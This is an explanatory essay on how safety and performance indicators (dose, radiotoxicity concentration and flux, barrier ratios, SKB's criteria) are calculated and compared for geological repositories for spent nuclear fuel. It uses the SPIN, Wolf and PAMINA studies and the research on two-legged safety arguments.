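To measure how single barriers perform, analysts divide the disposal system into compartments. *Safety and performance indicator calculation methodology* (Schröder and Rosca-Bocancea, 2016) uses five for the Dutch programme: the waste packages, the other engineered barriers, the host rock, the surrounding geosphere and the biosphere. The simplest performance indicator is the inventory in each compartment at a given time, which analysts can express as radiotoxicity.

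Plotting this for every compartment shows where the hazard is and how it moves. Engineers can also calculate the flux from each compartment into the next. A large drop in the flux across the clay shows that the clay is holding radionuclides back.

Fluxes can also reveal quirks of the release model that a graph of dose alone would be unlikely to show. In the German assessment in SPIN, the calculated flux of uranium-238 out of the waste packages became negative for more than a million years, meaning that uranium moved back into them. The model limited how much uranium could dissolve inside the packages but not in the surrounding clay, so plutonium-242 decaying in the clay could raise the uranium concentration there above the limit inside.

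The flux out of a barrier can be low because little reached it, even if the barrier works poorly. Schröder and Rosca-Bocancea therefore add up the releases over time and compare what leaves each part of the system with what entered it. The values in the table are invented.

| Part of the system | Ratio | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Radiotoxicity in the packages when they fail / radiotoxicity at disposal | 0.1 |
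| Slow release | Radiotoxicity that leaves the packages / radiotoxicity when they fail | 0.01 |
| Host rock | Radiotoxicity that leaves the host rock / what left the packages | 0.001 |
| Surrounding geosphere | Radiotoxicity that reaches the biosphere / what left the host rock | 0.5 |

Each denominator after the first cancels the numerator before it, so multiplying the four ratios gives the fraction of the original radiotoxicity that reaches the biosphere:

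0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The Dutch method also calculates each part's percentage contribution by dividing the inverse of its ratio by the sum of all four inverses. In the example the inverses are 10, 100, 1,000 and 2, so the method attributes 90% of the performance to the host rock and 0.9% to containment. This understates containment, because without it the release would be ten times as large. Contributions that multiply are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where containment accounts for 16% and the host rock for 48%.

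Calling the overall result a fraction is also slightly misleading when it covers many radionuclides, because it can exceed 1. Radium-226 has a half-life of only 1,600 years, but the waste keeps producing more of it, and the integrated flux still counts radium that has decayed. If radium leaves a compartment at a steady rate for a million years, the integrated flux is about 400 times the activity that still exists outside the compartment. Becker and colleagues noted that the integrated radiotoxicity flux out of the waste packages could eventually exceed the radiotoxicity that was in the waste after 100 years of cooling.

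The ratio is more reliable for a single radionuclide that no other radionuclide decays into. In the Finnish calculation, 98% of the iodine-129 in the defective canister reached the biosphere within a million years. The figure for the canister's total radiotoxicity was 1.5 parts in a million. An operator who quotes only the total therefore does not show how much of the least-contained radionuclide escapes.

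### Travel time and half-life

The difference comes from how long a radionuclide takes to cross a barrier relative to how fast it decays. Becker and colleagues calculated typical transport times for the four granite designs.

| Radionuclide | Half-life (years) | Time through the clay buffer (years) | Time through the rock (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 15.7 million | 73 to 316 | 31 to 71,000 |
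| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 | 79,000 to 1.4 million | 6 million to 30 million |
| Americium-241 | 432 | 79,000 to 1.25 million | 520,000 to 24 million |

Iodine-129 dissolves easily and hardly attaches to clay or granite. The most effective of the four rocks delays it for 71,000 years, more than 2,000 times as long as the least effective. That is still less than a hundredth of its half-life, so more than 99% of the iodine has not decayed by the time it leaves the rock. Protection from iodine-129 therefore has to come mainly from intact containers, slow dissolution of the waste and dilution.

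Plutonium and americium bind strongly to mineral surfaces. Plutonium-239 takes about 250 of its half-lives to pass through even the rock with the fastest transport, and americium-241 takes about 1,200. Practically none of either would reach the surface by this route, although their decay products might.

Becker and colleagues took a transport time of ten half-lives or more to mean that only a very small fraction of a radionuclide gets through. This is right if all the atoms travel at the same speed, since about a thousandth remains after ten half-lives. In the clay, however, radionuclides move by diffusion, a random spreading in which some atoms cross much sooner than others. The IAEA warned that a transfer time for diffusion is only a typical value, defined somewhat arbitrarily.

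Suppose an analyst defines the transport time as the square of the clay's thickness, multiplied by the retardation factor (how much the clay slows the radionuclide) and divided by the diffusion coefficient. If that time equals ten half-lives, and water outside the clay carries away whatever emerges, the steady flux out as a share of the flux in is

1 / cosh √(10 × ln 2) ≈ 0.14

That is about a seventh rather than a thousandth. In the Spanish design, for example, radium-226 takes nearly four half-lives to cross the buffer, yet Becker and colleagues found that a significant fraction gets through. The comparison is therefore convincing when the transport time is hundreds of half-lives, as for americium, but a transport time of only five or ten half-lives requires a full calculation.

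### SKB's criteria for the condition of each barrier

All these performance indicators come from the release model. SKB, the company responsible for disposing of Sweden's spent fuel, also uses measures of the barriers' physical condition. It first identifies safety functions, the tasks that each barrier must perform, such as resisting corrosion. A safety function indicator is a measurable or calculable quantity that shows how well the barrier performs one of these tasks. Unlike a flux, most of these quantities do not depend on whether radionuclides have reached the barrier.

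SKB's design, like Posiva's, places copper canisters with iron inserts in bentonite clay deep in crystalline rock. The NEA published SKB's indicators, including these:

| Barrier | Indicator | Criterion | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canister | Copper thickness | Above zero everywhere | Prevent corrosion from breaching the canister |
| Canister | Pressure from all sides | Below 45 megapascals (MPa) | Prevent collapse |
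| Buffer | Hydraulic conductivity | Below 10⁻¹² metres per second | Stop water from flowing through the clay |
| Buffer | Swelling pressure | Above 1 MPa and below 15 MPa | Keep the clay tight without pressing too hard on canister and rock |
| Buffer | Density | Below 2,050 kg/m³ | Cushion the canister if the rock shifts |
| Buffer | Temperature | Above −4 °C and below 100 °C | Prevent freezing and mineral changes |
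| Rock | Positive charge of ions dissolved in the groundwater | Above 4 millimoles per litre | Prevent the clay from eroding |
| Rock | Shear movement at a canister position | Below 5 centimetres | Protect the canister |

Some of these requirements conflict. The clay must be dense enough to suppress microbes, whose activity can promote corrosion, but not so dense that it transmits too much of a rock movement to the canister. SKB has set no numerical limit for several other indicators, such as the concentration of sulphide in the groundwater, because a repository usually deteriorates gradually and no single value separates good performance from bad.

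Analysts use most of the criteria to decide whether they may leave a harmful process out of the assessment. A repository that fails one may still be safe, if the effect of that process is acceptable. For example, if the groundwater has at least 4 millimoles of charge per litre, analysts can ignore erosion of the clay. If it has less, they must calculate how much clay disappears, how far its density and swelling pressure fall, and whether the canister corrodes faster.

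The temperature limit works in a similar way. According to SKB (2011), overheating could turn the clay's swelling mineral, montmorillonite, into illite, which doesn't swell. The clay would then let more water through and press less firmly against its surroundings. SKB expected the actual rise in temperature to have no significant effect on the clay buffer.

The copper criterion relates more directly to containment, because a canister no longer contains its waste once the thickness reaches zero at any point. Safety then depends on how well the remaining barriers delay the release. The repository as a whole may still meet the regulator's risk limit if a canister fails, but meeting every criterion does not guarantee that it will. As with the Finnish release limits, a pass also does not show how small the margin was. The *Canister production report* specifies a copper shell 5 centimetres thick,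 but a canister with 1 millimetre left would pass the same test as a new one.

SKB also uses the criteria to look for ways the repository could fail. To investigate the collapse of a canister, its analysts combine the thickest plausible glacier with the densest clay. In round numbers, ice 3 kilometres thick exerts a pressure of about 27 MPa, groundwater at a depth of 500 metres adds 5 MPa, and clay at its upper limit adds 15 MPa. The total of 47 MPa exceeds the canister's criterion of 45 MPa, even though the clay meets its own criterion.

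Exceeding 45 MPa would not necessarily crush a canister. SKB sets separate design requirements for the canister as built, whereas the criteria apply throughout the assessment period. In *Post-closure safety evaluation of a carbon steel KBS-3 canister insert*, Hedin, Alvestav and colleagues (2025) calculated that an alternative insert would meet a design requirement of 50 MPa, and they checked their calculations with pressure tests.

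In *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), SKB ruled out canister collapse under such pressure. It could not rule out failure by corrosion or by an earthquake that shifts the rock across a canister. SKB therefore calculated releases for both, and also for the collapse it had ruled out, to show how the other barriers would perform.

Regulators rarely prescribe safety functions or criteria of this kind, because the right ones depend on the repository's design. A criterion for copper, for example, is useless in a salt repository, where stress in the rock may be a better indicator. A detailed rule would assume that the repository works in one way, which was one difficulty with the American requirements for waste packages. According to the NEA, regulators can still learn from targets that an operator sets for itself. The operator's response to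 missing one shows how seriously it takes safety.

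## What happened when the indicators were calculated for real designs

SKB's criteria for copper and clay apply only to designs like its own, but analysts can calculate concentrations and fluxes for any repository. Between 2000 and 2002, Becker and colleagues calculated them for four designs in the SPIN project. Later projects did the same for repositories in salt and clay. Nearly every result was below its reference value, so those results are less informative than the cases where two indicators disagreed.

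### Four granite repositories

The SPIN teams recalculated existing national assessments and expressed the results as six of the seven safety indicators and twelve of the fourteen performance indicators they had identified. They left out some candidates from the literature, including risk, the collective dose to a whole population, and the dose to animals and plants.

| | Spain | Germany | Switzerland | Finland |
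|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | Spent fuel | Spent fuel | Vitrified waste | Spent fuel |
| Fuel behind the calculated release (tonnes) | 6,640 | 6,250 | 3,730, reprocessed | 2.14 |
| Containers that fail | 3,600 | 3,900 | 2,693 | 1 |
| Container lifetime (years) | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 or 10,000 |
| Time groundwater takes through the rock (years) | 8,400 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Water that dilutes the release (million m³ per year) | 1 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

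These assessments differ in their assumptions as well as their geology. The Spanish team followed the groundwater for 4.6 kilometres to a river. The German and Swiss teams followed it for only 200 metres, to the nearest large fracture zone, and assumed that it then reached the surface quickly. The German team also assumed that three quarters of the waste lay in parts of the rock where water moves too slowly for that waste to contribute to the results. If all 25,000 tonnes of German fuel had contributed equally, every German result would have been four times as high.

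The Finnish team modelled a single defective canister. In one scenario it has a 5-square-millimetre hole from the start, and in the other it disappears after 10,000 years. Finland was the only one of the four with a chosen site, Olkiluoto. The Spanish and German sites were hypothetical.

### The peaks and their reference values

| Indicator | Lowest peak | Highest peak | Reference value | Highest peak as a share of it |
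|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (Sv per year) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 to 10% |
| Radiotoxicity concentration (Sv/m³) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8% |
| Radiotoxicity flux (Sv per year) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 | 60 | 2.7% |
| Time-integrated flux after 10 million years (Sv) | about 450, after 1 million years | 1.2 million | 600 million | 0.2% |
| Sum of ratios to the Finnish release limits | 10⁻⁴ | above 1 | 1 | above 100% |

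Finland had the lowest peak for every indicator. Spain had the highest peak concentration, and Spain and Germany shared the highest peak flux. The calculated dose for Switzerland was about a hundred times lower than for Spain or Germany, mainly because reprocessing removes most of the iodine-129 from the fuel, leaving almost none in the vitrified waste.

The Finnish results look best only because they cover one canister. Assuming that all 1,400 or so canisters have the same small hole and release into the same water is extreme, but it makes the Finnish results comparable with the others. The flux would then rise to about 0.46 Sv per year, still well below the Spanish and German values. The concentration would rise to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³, three times the Spanish peak and the highest of the four, because the Finnish assessment dilutes the release in so little water. Finland's low figures therefore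 depend on the claim that nearly all canisters stay intact, which neither indicator tests.

How large the safety margins seem also depends on the reference value. The Spanish peak concentration is 8% of SPIN's value for granite groundwater, but 80% of the stricter value that GRS later derived from German drinking water. If all the canisters in the Finnish repository were defective, the concentration would reach 26% of SPIN's value and 260% of the GRS one. An operator could truthfully describe the same Spanish result as far below natural levels or as close to the limit a cautious analyst would accept.

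The two radiotoxicity indicators are also closely related. A flux of 60 Sv per year, dissolved in 3 million cubic metres of water, gives exactly SPIN's reference concentration of 2 × 10⁻⁵ Sv/m³. For a repository whose release enters V cubic metres of water a year, it follows that

share of the flux reference / share of the concentration reference = V / 3 million

The concentration test is therefore the stricter one for Spain, with 1 million cubic metres, and the flux test is the stricter one for Germany, with 8 million. The German peak flux is 2.7% of its reference value, while the corresponding concentration is 1% of its own. Within each study, the flux and concentration curves have the same shape, so which radionuclide matters, and when, is always the same for both. The dose curve in the Finnish study also has this shape, because the only exposure it includes is drinking 500 litres of the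 water a year.

### Where the German results disagreed

In the German model, carbon-14 and caesium-135 supplied most of the dose, while iodine-129 supplied nearly all the radiotoxicity in the water. Becker and colleagues inferred that people in the model receive more of their dose through other routes than through drinking.

These routes include fish from contaminated ponds, irrigated crops, and milk and meat from cattle that drink the water. They raise the dose from caesium-135 to about 13 times that from an amount of iodine-129 with the same radiotoxicity, and the dose from carbon-14 even further, so an assessment of the water alone would have identified the wrong radionuclide as the main concern.

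Carbon-14 also helps explain why the German design passed the comparisons with nature but exceeded the Finnish release limits. The next table compares two releases in the German model. The iodine release would by itself produce the whole calculated peak flux of 1.6 Sv per year. The carbon-14 release is hypothetical, but its size is plausible.

| | Iodine-129, 0.015 GBq per year | Carbon-14, 0.4 GBq per year |
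|---|---|---|
| Radiotoxicity flux (Sv per year) | 1.6 | 0.23 |
| Share of SPIN's flux reference | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Dose in the German model (microsieverts per year) | 0.7 | 5 |
| Share of the Finnish release limit | 15% | 133% |

Carbon-14 alone can exceed the Finnish limit, although it contributes almost nothing to the radiotoxicity flux. Its dose of 5 microsieverts is a twentieth of Finland's dose limit of 0.1 millisieverts.

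The dose in the German assessment is so low because the assessment assumes that the release is diluted in 8 million cubic metres of water. If it assumed 100,000 cubic metres, as the Finnish assessment does, and kept the German assumptions about people's habits, the dose would be 80 times as high, or 0.4 mSv a year.

Becker and colleagues attributed the failure to the Finnish limits, which they considered unsuitable for sites other than Olkiluoto. This is legally correct. The result still shows how much the German design relied on a large aquifer, which the comparisons with nature had not revealed, though it does not show that the design was unsafe.

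### SPIN's criteria and verdicts

A safety indicator had to measure the safety of the whole system, have a reference value relevant to safety, weight the radionuclides in a way relevant to safety, and be calculable with existing models. Becker and colleagues then asked whether each indicator was easy to understand, whether it added anything to the others, and whether it avoided assumptions about dilution and human exposure.

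| Indicator | Main weakness | Verdict | Preferred period after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Depends on habits and dilution | Keep | First several thousand years |
| Radiotoxicity concentration in biosphere water | Depends on dilution | Keep | Several thousand to several tens of thousands of years |
| Radiotoxicity flux from the geosphere | Reference value needs a model | Keep | Later periods, including hundreds of thousands of years and more |
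| Time-integrated radiotoxicity flux | Reference value not relevant to safety; adds little to the flux | Reject | |
| Radiotoxicity outside the geosphere | The same | Reject | |
| Concentrations relative to a reference for each radionuclide | No reference values for many artificial radionuclides | Not usable without them | |
| Fluxes relative to a reference for each radionuclide | No generally valid reference values | Usable only where a regulator sets them | |

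Each of the three remaining indicators has a preferred period, but Becker and colleagues wanted operators to calculate all three for the whole assessment. The emphasis would shift from one indicator to the next as assumptions about people, and then about rivers, become less useful.

The radiotoxicity flux is the only indicator that satisfies every item on the list. An indicator scores better on two of the four assessment criteria if it leaves out an uncertain step, and no criterion covers how close it is to actual harm. Dose scores lower because it includes the steps that connect a release to a person. Becker and colleagues acknowledged elsewhere that dose is the only one of the seven indicators that directly measures human safety, and they kept it as the basic indicator despite its lower score.

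They also qualified their support for the flux. They concluded that when the natural flux is calculated from a measured concentration and the present groundwater flow, as it often is, comparing the repository's flux with it adds nothing to the comparison of concentrations. For the Spanish river, multiplying the GRS reference concentration of 2 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³ by 1 million cubic metres a year gives a reference flux of 2 Sv per year. The Spanish peak of 1.6 Sv per year is 80% of that, the same share as for the concentration.

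### What the performance indicators added

The performance indicators showed how much the barriers reduced the radiotoxicity flux. Over the long term, the clay around the containers reduced it by a factor of 10 to 100. The rock reduced it by a further factor of 1,000 to 100,000 for spent fuel, and by about 100 for vitrified waste.

Most of the reduction for spent fuel is in radium-226, which gets through the clay but decays within the first few metres of rock. The large factor is a poor measure of what happens to iodine-129, which the rock hardly holds back.

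A small overall release can hide the same difference between radionuclides. The next table gives the total radiotoxicity that reaches the surface over 10 million years (1 million for Finland) as a share of the waste's radiotoxicity at closure.

| | Radiotoxicity at closure (Sv) | Radiotoxicity released (Sv) | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 8.0 × 10¹¹ | 680,000 | 0.9 in a million |
| Germany | 7.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 million | 1.6 in a million |
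| Finland, one canister | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 450 | 1.5 in a million |
| Switzerland | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 140,000 | 8.3 in a million |

By this measure the Swiss repository performs worst, although it releases much less than the Spanish and German ones and causes about a hundredth of their dose. Its fraction is high because reprocessing has already removed most of the radiotoxicity that would have stayed in the ground. For caesium-135, which dominates the Swiss dose, 94% of the original activity reaches the surface.

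Becker and colleagues suggested three statements from the German results for explaining a repository to the public:

- Only 25% of the waste has the potential to reach the surface environment.
- Of the radiotoxicity in that part, only 1.6 millionths will reach it.
- On the way from the container to the biosphere, dilution lowers concentrations to less than a two-millionth.

Each statement matches the calculation, but together they are too reassuring. The 25% was an assumption about water flow, not a result. The 1.6 millionths is an average over all radionuclides, but Becker and colleagues found that long-lived, mobile ones escape almost completely.

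Specialists can misread these indicators too. In the Swiss and Finnish calculations, the radiotoxicity outside the waste was almost the same as that outside the whole waste package. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding from this that uranium's low solubility inside the package hardly matters. The uranium stays inside, but some of its decay products pass into the clay and carry most of the radiotoxicity. If the uranium could dissolve freely, the radiotoxicity that got past the clay and the rock could be far greater.

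### A repository in salt

Becker and colleagues had tested only granite, though they thought their conclusions might apply more widely. In 2008, Wolf and colleagues applied the three surviving safety indicators to hypothetical German repositories in salt and clay.

Salt was an unusual case because every indicator is zero if the repository develops as expected. Undisturbed rock salt is dry and creeps under pressure, closing fractures and other open spaces, so no dissolved radionuclides leave the repository. To get nonzero values, Wolf and colleagues had to assume that something went wrong, and chose two pessimistic cases for a repository 870 metres deep.

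In one case the shaft and tunnel seals both fail. From the start, the tunnel seals are a hundred times more permeable than planned, and 50 years after closure the shaft seal becomes a thousand times more permeable. Almost 28,000 cubic metres of brine flow into the repository over a million years, and most of it later flows out again.

The dose peaks at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ Sv a year, about a sixth of the reference value of 10⁻⁴. Caesium-135 and iodine-129 account for nearly all of it, and their contributions peak about 24,000 and 17,000 years after closure. The concentration and the flux stay just below their reference values from about 7,000 to 40,000 years after closure.

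Wolf and colleagues then varied the date when the shaft seal fails.

| Shaft seal fails after | Dose | Concentration and flux |
|---|---|---|
| 75 years | About a hundredth of the reference value | About a tenth |
| 50 years | About a sixth | Just below the reference value |
| 25 years | Below the reference value | Above it from about 9,000 to 30,000 years |

If the seal fails after 25 years, the repository passes on dose but fails on both radiotoxicity indicators, again because of how each indicator weights the radionuclides. The next table shows, for each radionuclide, the dose in the GRS model from well water at the reference concentration if that radionuclide supplies all the radiotoxicity.

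| Radionuclide | Dose (mSv per year) | Share of the dose reference |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Caesium-135 | 0.06 | 57% |
| Carbon-14 | 0.16 | 159% |
| Selenium-79 | 0.23 | 234% |

For iodine, the concentration test is ten times as strict as the dose test, while for carbon and selenium the dose test is stricter. Iodine supplies most of the radiotoxicity from the salt repository, so the concentration exceeds its reference value before the dose does.

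Water that fails the concentration test is not necessarily dangerous, since the GRS reference value is only about a quarter of the natural radiotoxicity of German drinking water, and the dose would still be below its own limit. But an operator who had promised to stay below all three values would have to explain why one of them could be disregarded. Wolf and colleagues concluded that calculating the three indicators increased confidence in the assessment, which is fair for the 50-year case. In the 25-year case, however, the indicators gave a split result, and nobody had decided in advance what should follow from one.

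In the other case, surveyors have overlooked two pockets of brine, each of 100 cubic metres, which flood two boreholes full of waste. The seals hold, and all three indicators stay more than four orders of magnitude below their reference values. If the salt creeps faster or slower, this margin shrinks but remains at least three orders of magnitude.

The two cases differ enormously because of what the analysts assumed about the seals. Wolf and colleagues recognised that the probability of each scenario is decisive for judging the results, and suggested adding risk-based indicators once those probabilities were available.

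### A repository in clay

For clay, Wolf and colleagues assumed that 5,350 canisters of spent fuel all fail after 2,500 years. The radionuclides then diffuse through 10 metres of bentonite and 30 metres of natural clay into groundwater that flows at 100,000 cubic metres a year. The model included no delay in the aquifer.

All three indicators stayed far below their reference values. They peaked at about 20,000 years because of carbon-14 and again at about 2 million years because of iodine-129. At the first peak, the three were almost equal relative to their reference values. After about 300,000 years, the dose fell to roughly a tenth of the other two on the same scale, because iodine-129 had replaced carbon-14 as the main contributor. When Wolf and colleagues made diffusion ten times faster or slower, the curves' relative positions did not change.

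That stability comes from the calculation itself, because the concentration in this model is the flux divided by 100,000 cubic metres. With reference values of 2 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³ for concentration and 0.1 Sv per year for flux, the flux as a fraction of its reference value is always exactly twice the concentration as a fraction of its own, however the clay behaves. In the salt model the factor is almost 1, because that model assumes 48,000 cubic metres of water, and 0.1 Sv in that volume gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³, close to the reference concentration.

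Wolf and colleagues recognized that all three indicators rested on more or less the same result, the flux out of the clay, and attributed their nearly equal values to chance. In their summary, however, they treated this agreement as confirmation because they had derived the reference values independently. The reference values did come from different data, but those data describe natural water and radiation limits, so they cannot be used to check whether the model's flux is right.

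The performance indicators revealed more about the clay. They showed that it held back 99.9999% of the radiotoxicity that left the containers over 100 million years. Technetium-99, which binds strongly to clay, travelled only a few metres in a million years, but about 60% of the iodine-129 eventually got through. The software could not calculate separately how much the bentonite and the natural clay each retained, which an engineer would want to know when deciding how much bentonite to use.

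### PAMINA

GRS continued this work in PAMINA, a European project on methods for assessing repositories. The project ran from 2006 to 2009 and involved 27 organisations from ten countries (Galson and Bailey, 2012, *Performance assessment and the safety case*).

Rübel, Becker and colleagues (2010) describe the German contribution in *Development of Performance Assessment Methodologies*. For salt, they added indicators based on risk and on power density in groundwater, which measures the energy that radioactive decay releases there. For clay, they improved the software and examined which inputs most influenced the dose and the performance indicators. In the Belgian contribution, described in *Testing Safety and Performance Indicators for a Geological Repository in Clay*, Marivoet, Weetjens and colleagues (2010) kept dose or risk as the main indicator, but wanted further indicators for the same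 reason as the SPIN teams.

The German team also ran its salt model thousands of times, varying six inputs at once:

- the permeability of the shaft seal;
- the permeability of the tunnel seals;
- the date when the shaft seal fails;
- the speed at which the salt creeps;
- how strongly the overlying rock holds back radionuclides;
- the flow of water in the aquifer.

Nothing escaped in about 85% of the runs. The permeability of the shaft seal mattered most. The 70% of runs with the tightest shaft seals contributed less than 1% of the average peak dose, so Rübel and colleagues calculated that if experiments could rule out the leakiest 30% of the range, the average would fall to about a hundredth of its value. The date of the seal's failure, which had decided between a pass and a fail in the 2008 test, had almost no practical effect here, where every other input varied too.

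The statistics also depended heavily on a few extreme runs. In one set of 6,054 runs, the 12 highest peaks accounted for half of the variance. A different random selection of runs could therefore have made several inputs look more or less important, and the team found that some of its statistical methods did rank the inputs inconsistently.

These results suggest that an operator with a salt repository would benefit more from better evidence about one seal than from another way of expressing the release. A concentration or flux calculated from the same runs would also be zero in 85% of them, and high in mostly the same few.

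### Dutch, Swiss and French safety cases

The Dutch programme OPERA used indicators much earlier, when the disposal process was still at a conceptual stage. Its researchers set out to write initial, conditional safety cases for two possible host rocks, Boom Clay and rock salt, more than ten years after the previous national research programme had ended. The safety cases were meant to organise research towards an eventual repository.

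This limits how useful a comparison with nature can be. Wolf and colleagues found that the natural flux was highly uncertain even at Gorleben, one of the most thoroughly investigated sites in Germany. The flux also depends on local groundwater, which a programme without a site cannot measure. The Dutch method's ratios for each barrier need no such reference value, and researchers can already use them to see which part of a design deserves more work.

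Switzerland has much more information about its rock. Wolf and colleagues cite the 2002 safety case by Nagra, the Swiss radioactive waste disposal organisation, as an example of a trend towards using radiotoxicity fluxes in addition to dose and risk. In November 2024, Nagra applied for a general licence for a repository in Opalinus Clay, the source of much of the data for the GRS clay test. Switzerland still judges compliance by a dose limit of 0.1 mSv a year.

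The French waste agency Andra applied in January 2023 for permission to build Cigéo, a repository in clay in eastern France. French safety guidance sets a dose criterion of 0.25 mSv a year for at least the first 10,000 years, after which the same figure is only a reference value. France thus deals with the growing uncertainty by giving the dose less legal weight, whereas SPIN proposed shifting the emphasis to a different quantity.

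## How much confidence a second indicator adds

In 2003 the IAEA recommended that operators use several indicators, because the strengths of one can make up for the weaknesses of another. It also expected that comparing the indicators with different yardsticks, such as dose limits and natural levels, would provide "independent measures of safety".

A second indicator can cover a gap left by the first, as the radiotoxicity flux does when nobody can predict diets. It can also confirm the first indicator's result, so a repository that passes both tests deserves more confidence than one that passes only one. However, this confirmation requires indicators that can be wrong independently, and dose, concentration and flux are mostly wrong in the same cases.

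### One release model, three results

For a single radionuclide, let s be the activity that the release model predicts will leave the rock each year, V the volume of water it enters, and D the dose coefficient. Let K be the yearly dose per unit of concentration in the water, including food chains and habits. Then

flux = s × D

concentration = s × D / V

dose = s × K / V

The release s appears in all three indicators, so an error in s multiplies all three by the same factor. Becker and colleagues point out that K also contains the dose coefficients. The indicators therefore weight radionuclides partly in the same way.

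| Source of error | Flux | Concentration | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenario, such as when a seal fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Containers, dissolution of the waste, movement through clay and rock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volume of water that dilutes the release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Food chains and habits | No | No | Yes |
| Natural reference value | Yes | Yes | No |

Every error in the calculated flux carries over to the concentration and the dose, which then add errors of their own. Some invented figures show how closely this links them. Let the release typically be wrong by a factor of ten (a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale), and let dilution and habits each be wrong by a factor of about three (0.5). If these three errors are unrelated, the correlation between the error in the flux and the error in the dose is

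1 / √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.82

In the distant future, dilution and people's habits might become as uncertain as the release, and the correlation would fall to 0.58. The two indicators would be more independent, but only because the dose had become less reliable, and the flux would be no more accurate than before.

Comparing results with different reference values does not reveal an error in the results themselves, just as comparing a suitcase's weight with two airlines' limits does not reveal that the scale is faulty.

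### When the flow of water cancels

For concentration and flux, even the yardsticks may be the same. Let F be the repository's radiotoxicity flux and n the natural radiotoxicity concentration. As a share of its reference value, the repository's concentration is

(F / V) / n = F / (n × V)

If the analyst obtains the natural flux by multiplying the natural concentration n by the same flow of water V, the repository's flux as a share of its own reference value is

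F / (n × V)

The two shares are identical because the flow cancels out, so a repository passes one test exactly when it passes the other, however the rock behaves. Becker and colleagues therefore concluded that the flux adds nothing when analysts derive its reference value this way.

SPIN's reference values for concentration and flux came from separate data, but dividing the flux value by the concentration value gives a flow of 3 million cubic metres a year, almost the same as the volume of groundwater in the two settings used to derive the flux value. The flux value is therefore, in effect, the concentration value multiplied by a standard flow.

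What the flux test adds then follows directly. A repository passes the concentration test if F is less than n × V, and the flux test if F is less than n × 3 million. To pass both, it needs

F < n × (the smaller of V and 3 million)

The flux test thus caps the credit an operator can take for dilution. It makes the assessment stricter for the German and Swiss designs, which assumed more water than the cap allows, and changes nothing for the Spanish and Finnish ones. The cap is useful, but a regulator could get the same effect by limiting V in the concentration test.

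### Arguments with two legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar problem. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) analysed the theory of arguments with two "legs", each of which supports the same claim from its own evidence and assumptions. Typically, one leg might rest on tests of the software and the other on a mathematical proof that it matches its specification. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, used a two-legged argument.

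In their model, a leg leaves some doubt, a, even if its assumptions are true, because the evidence is limited. There is also a probability p that the assumptions are false, in which case the model cautiously treats the claim as false. The total doubt is then at most

a × (1 − p) + p

With two legs, the claim loses all support only if both sets of assumptions are false. If the probability of that is r, and two sound legs count for no more than one, the doubt is at most

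a × (1 − r) + r

Bloomfield and Littlewood set both a and p to 0.1 and varied r.

| Argument | r | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | | 81% |
| Two legs whose assumptions are always false together | 0.1 | 81% |
| Two legs with partly linked assumptions | 0.05 | 85.5% |
| Two legs whose assumptions are false together only as often as chance would predict | 0.01 | 89.1% |
| Two legs whose assumptions are never both false | 0 | 90% |

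The value of a second leg therefore depends on r. A flux calculation assumes only that the release model is right, while a dose calculation also assumes that the dilution and the habits are right. Whenever the release model is wrong, both sets of assumptions are false. This makes r equal to the flux calculation's own p, so adding a dose calculation gives no more confidence than the flux calculation alone.

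More evidence of the same kind does not help much. Bloomfield and Littlewood give the example of software that handles 4,603 test cases without a failure, which supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. If there is a 1% chance that the tests did not represent real use, the doubt roughly doubles to 2%, and more tests of the same kind cannot reduce it below 1%. An operator who runs a release model thousands of times has the same problem if every run leaves out the same fast path through the rock.

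They also doubted that the assumptions behind two legs are ever truly independent. Someone who discovers that one assumption is false learns that they understand the system less well than they thought, and should trust the other assumption less. They noted that even physicists, with rival teams all over the world, had been overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants for more than a century.

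Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined the testing leg and the proof leg with a Bayesian network, a model of how evidence about one thing changes the probability of others. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and the two together left 0.045. The second leg cut the doubt by more than half, though treating the legs as independent and multiplying their doubts would have given 0.014. In another example, where the legs' assumptions were more strongly linked, the doubts were 0.12 and 0.074 separately and 0.062 together, so adding the weaker leg to the stronger one cut the doubt by only about a sixth.

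They also found that a favourable result can lower confidence. In one case, 10,006 tests without a failure gave 99.96% confidence in the software, but adding a successful proof reduced this to 96.7%. The proof alone gave 96.6%, up from 80% with no evidence. Littlewood and Wright had assumed that any software would pass a proof against a wrong specification. Faulty software would almost never pass against a correct one, and perfect software was unlikely to begin with. A successful proof therefore raised the probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.

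They conceded that some of the numbers in this case looked unrealistic, but the reasoning applies to repositories too. If the calculated release is zero in every scenario, a reviewer may reasonably suspect that the model is missing a pathway.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what these links could mean for a repository. Before any assessment, let the chance that the repository is unsafe be 10%. A safe repository always passes each indicator, and an unsafe one wrongly passes each indicator 20% of the time. After one pass, the chance that the repository is unsafe is

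(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If the errors in two indicators are independent, an unsafe repository passes both only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and two passes leave

(0.1 × 0.04) / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9) ≈ 0.44%

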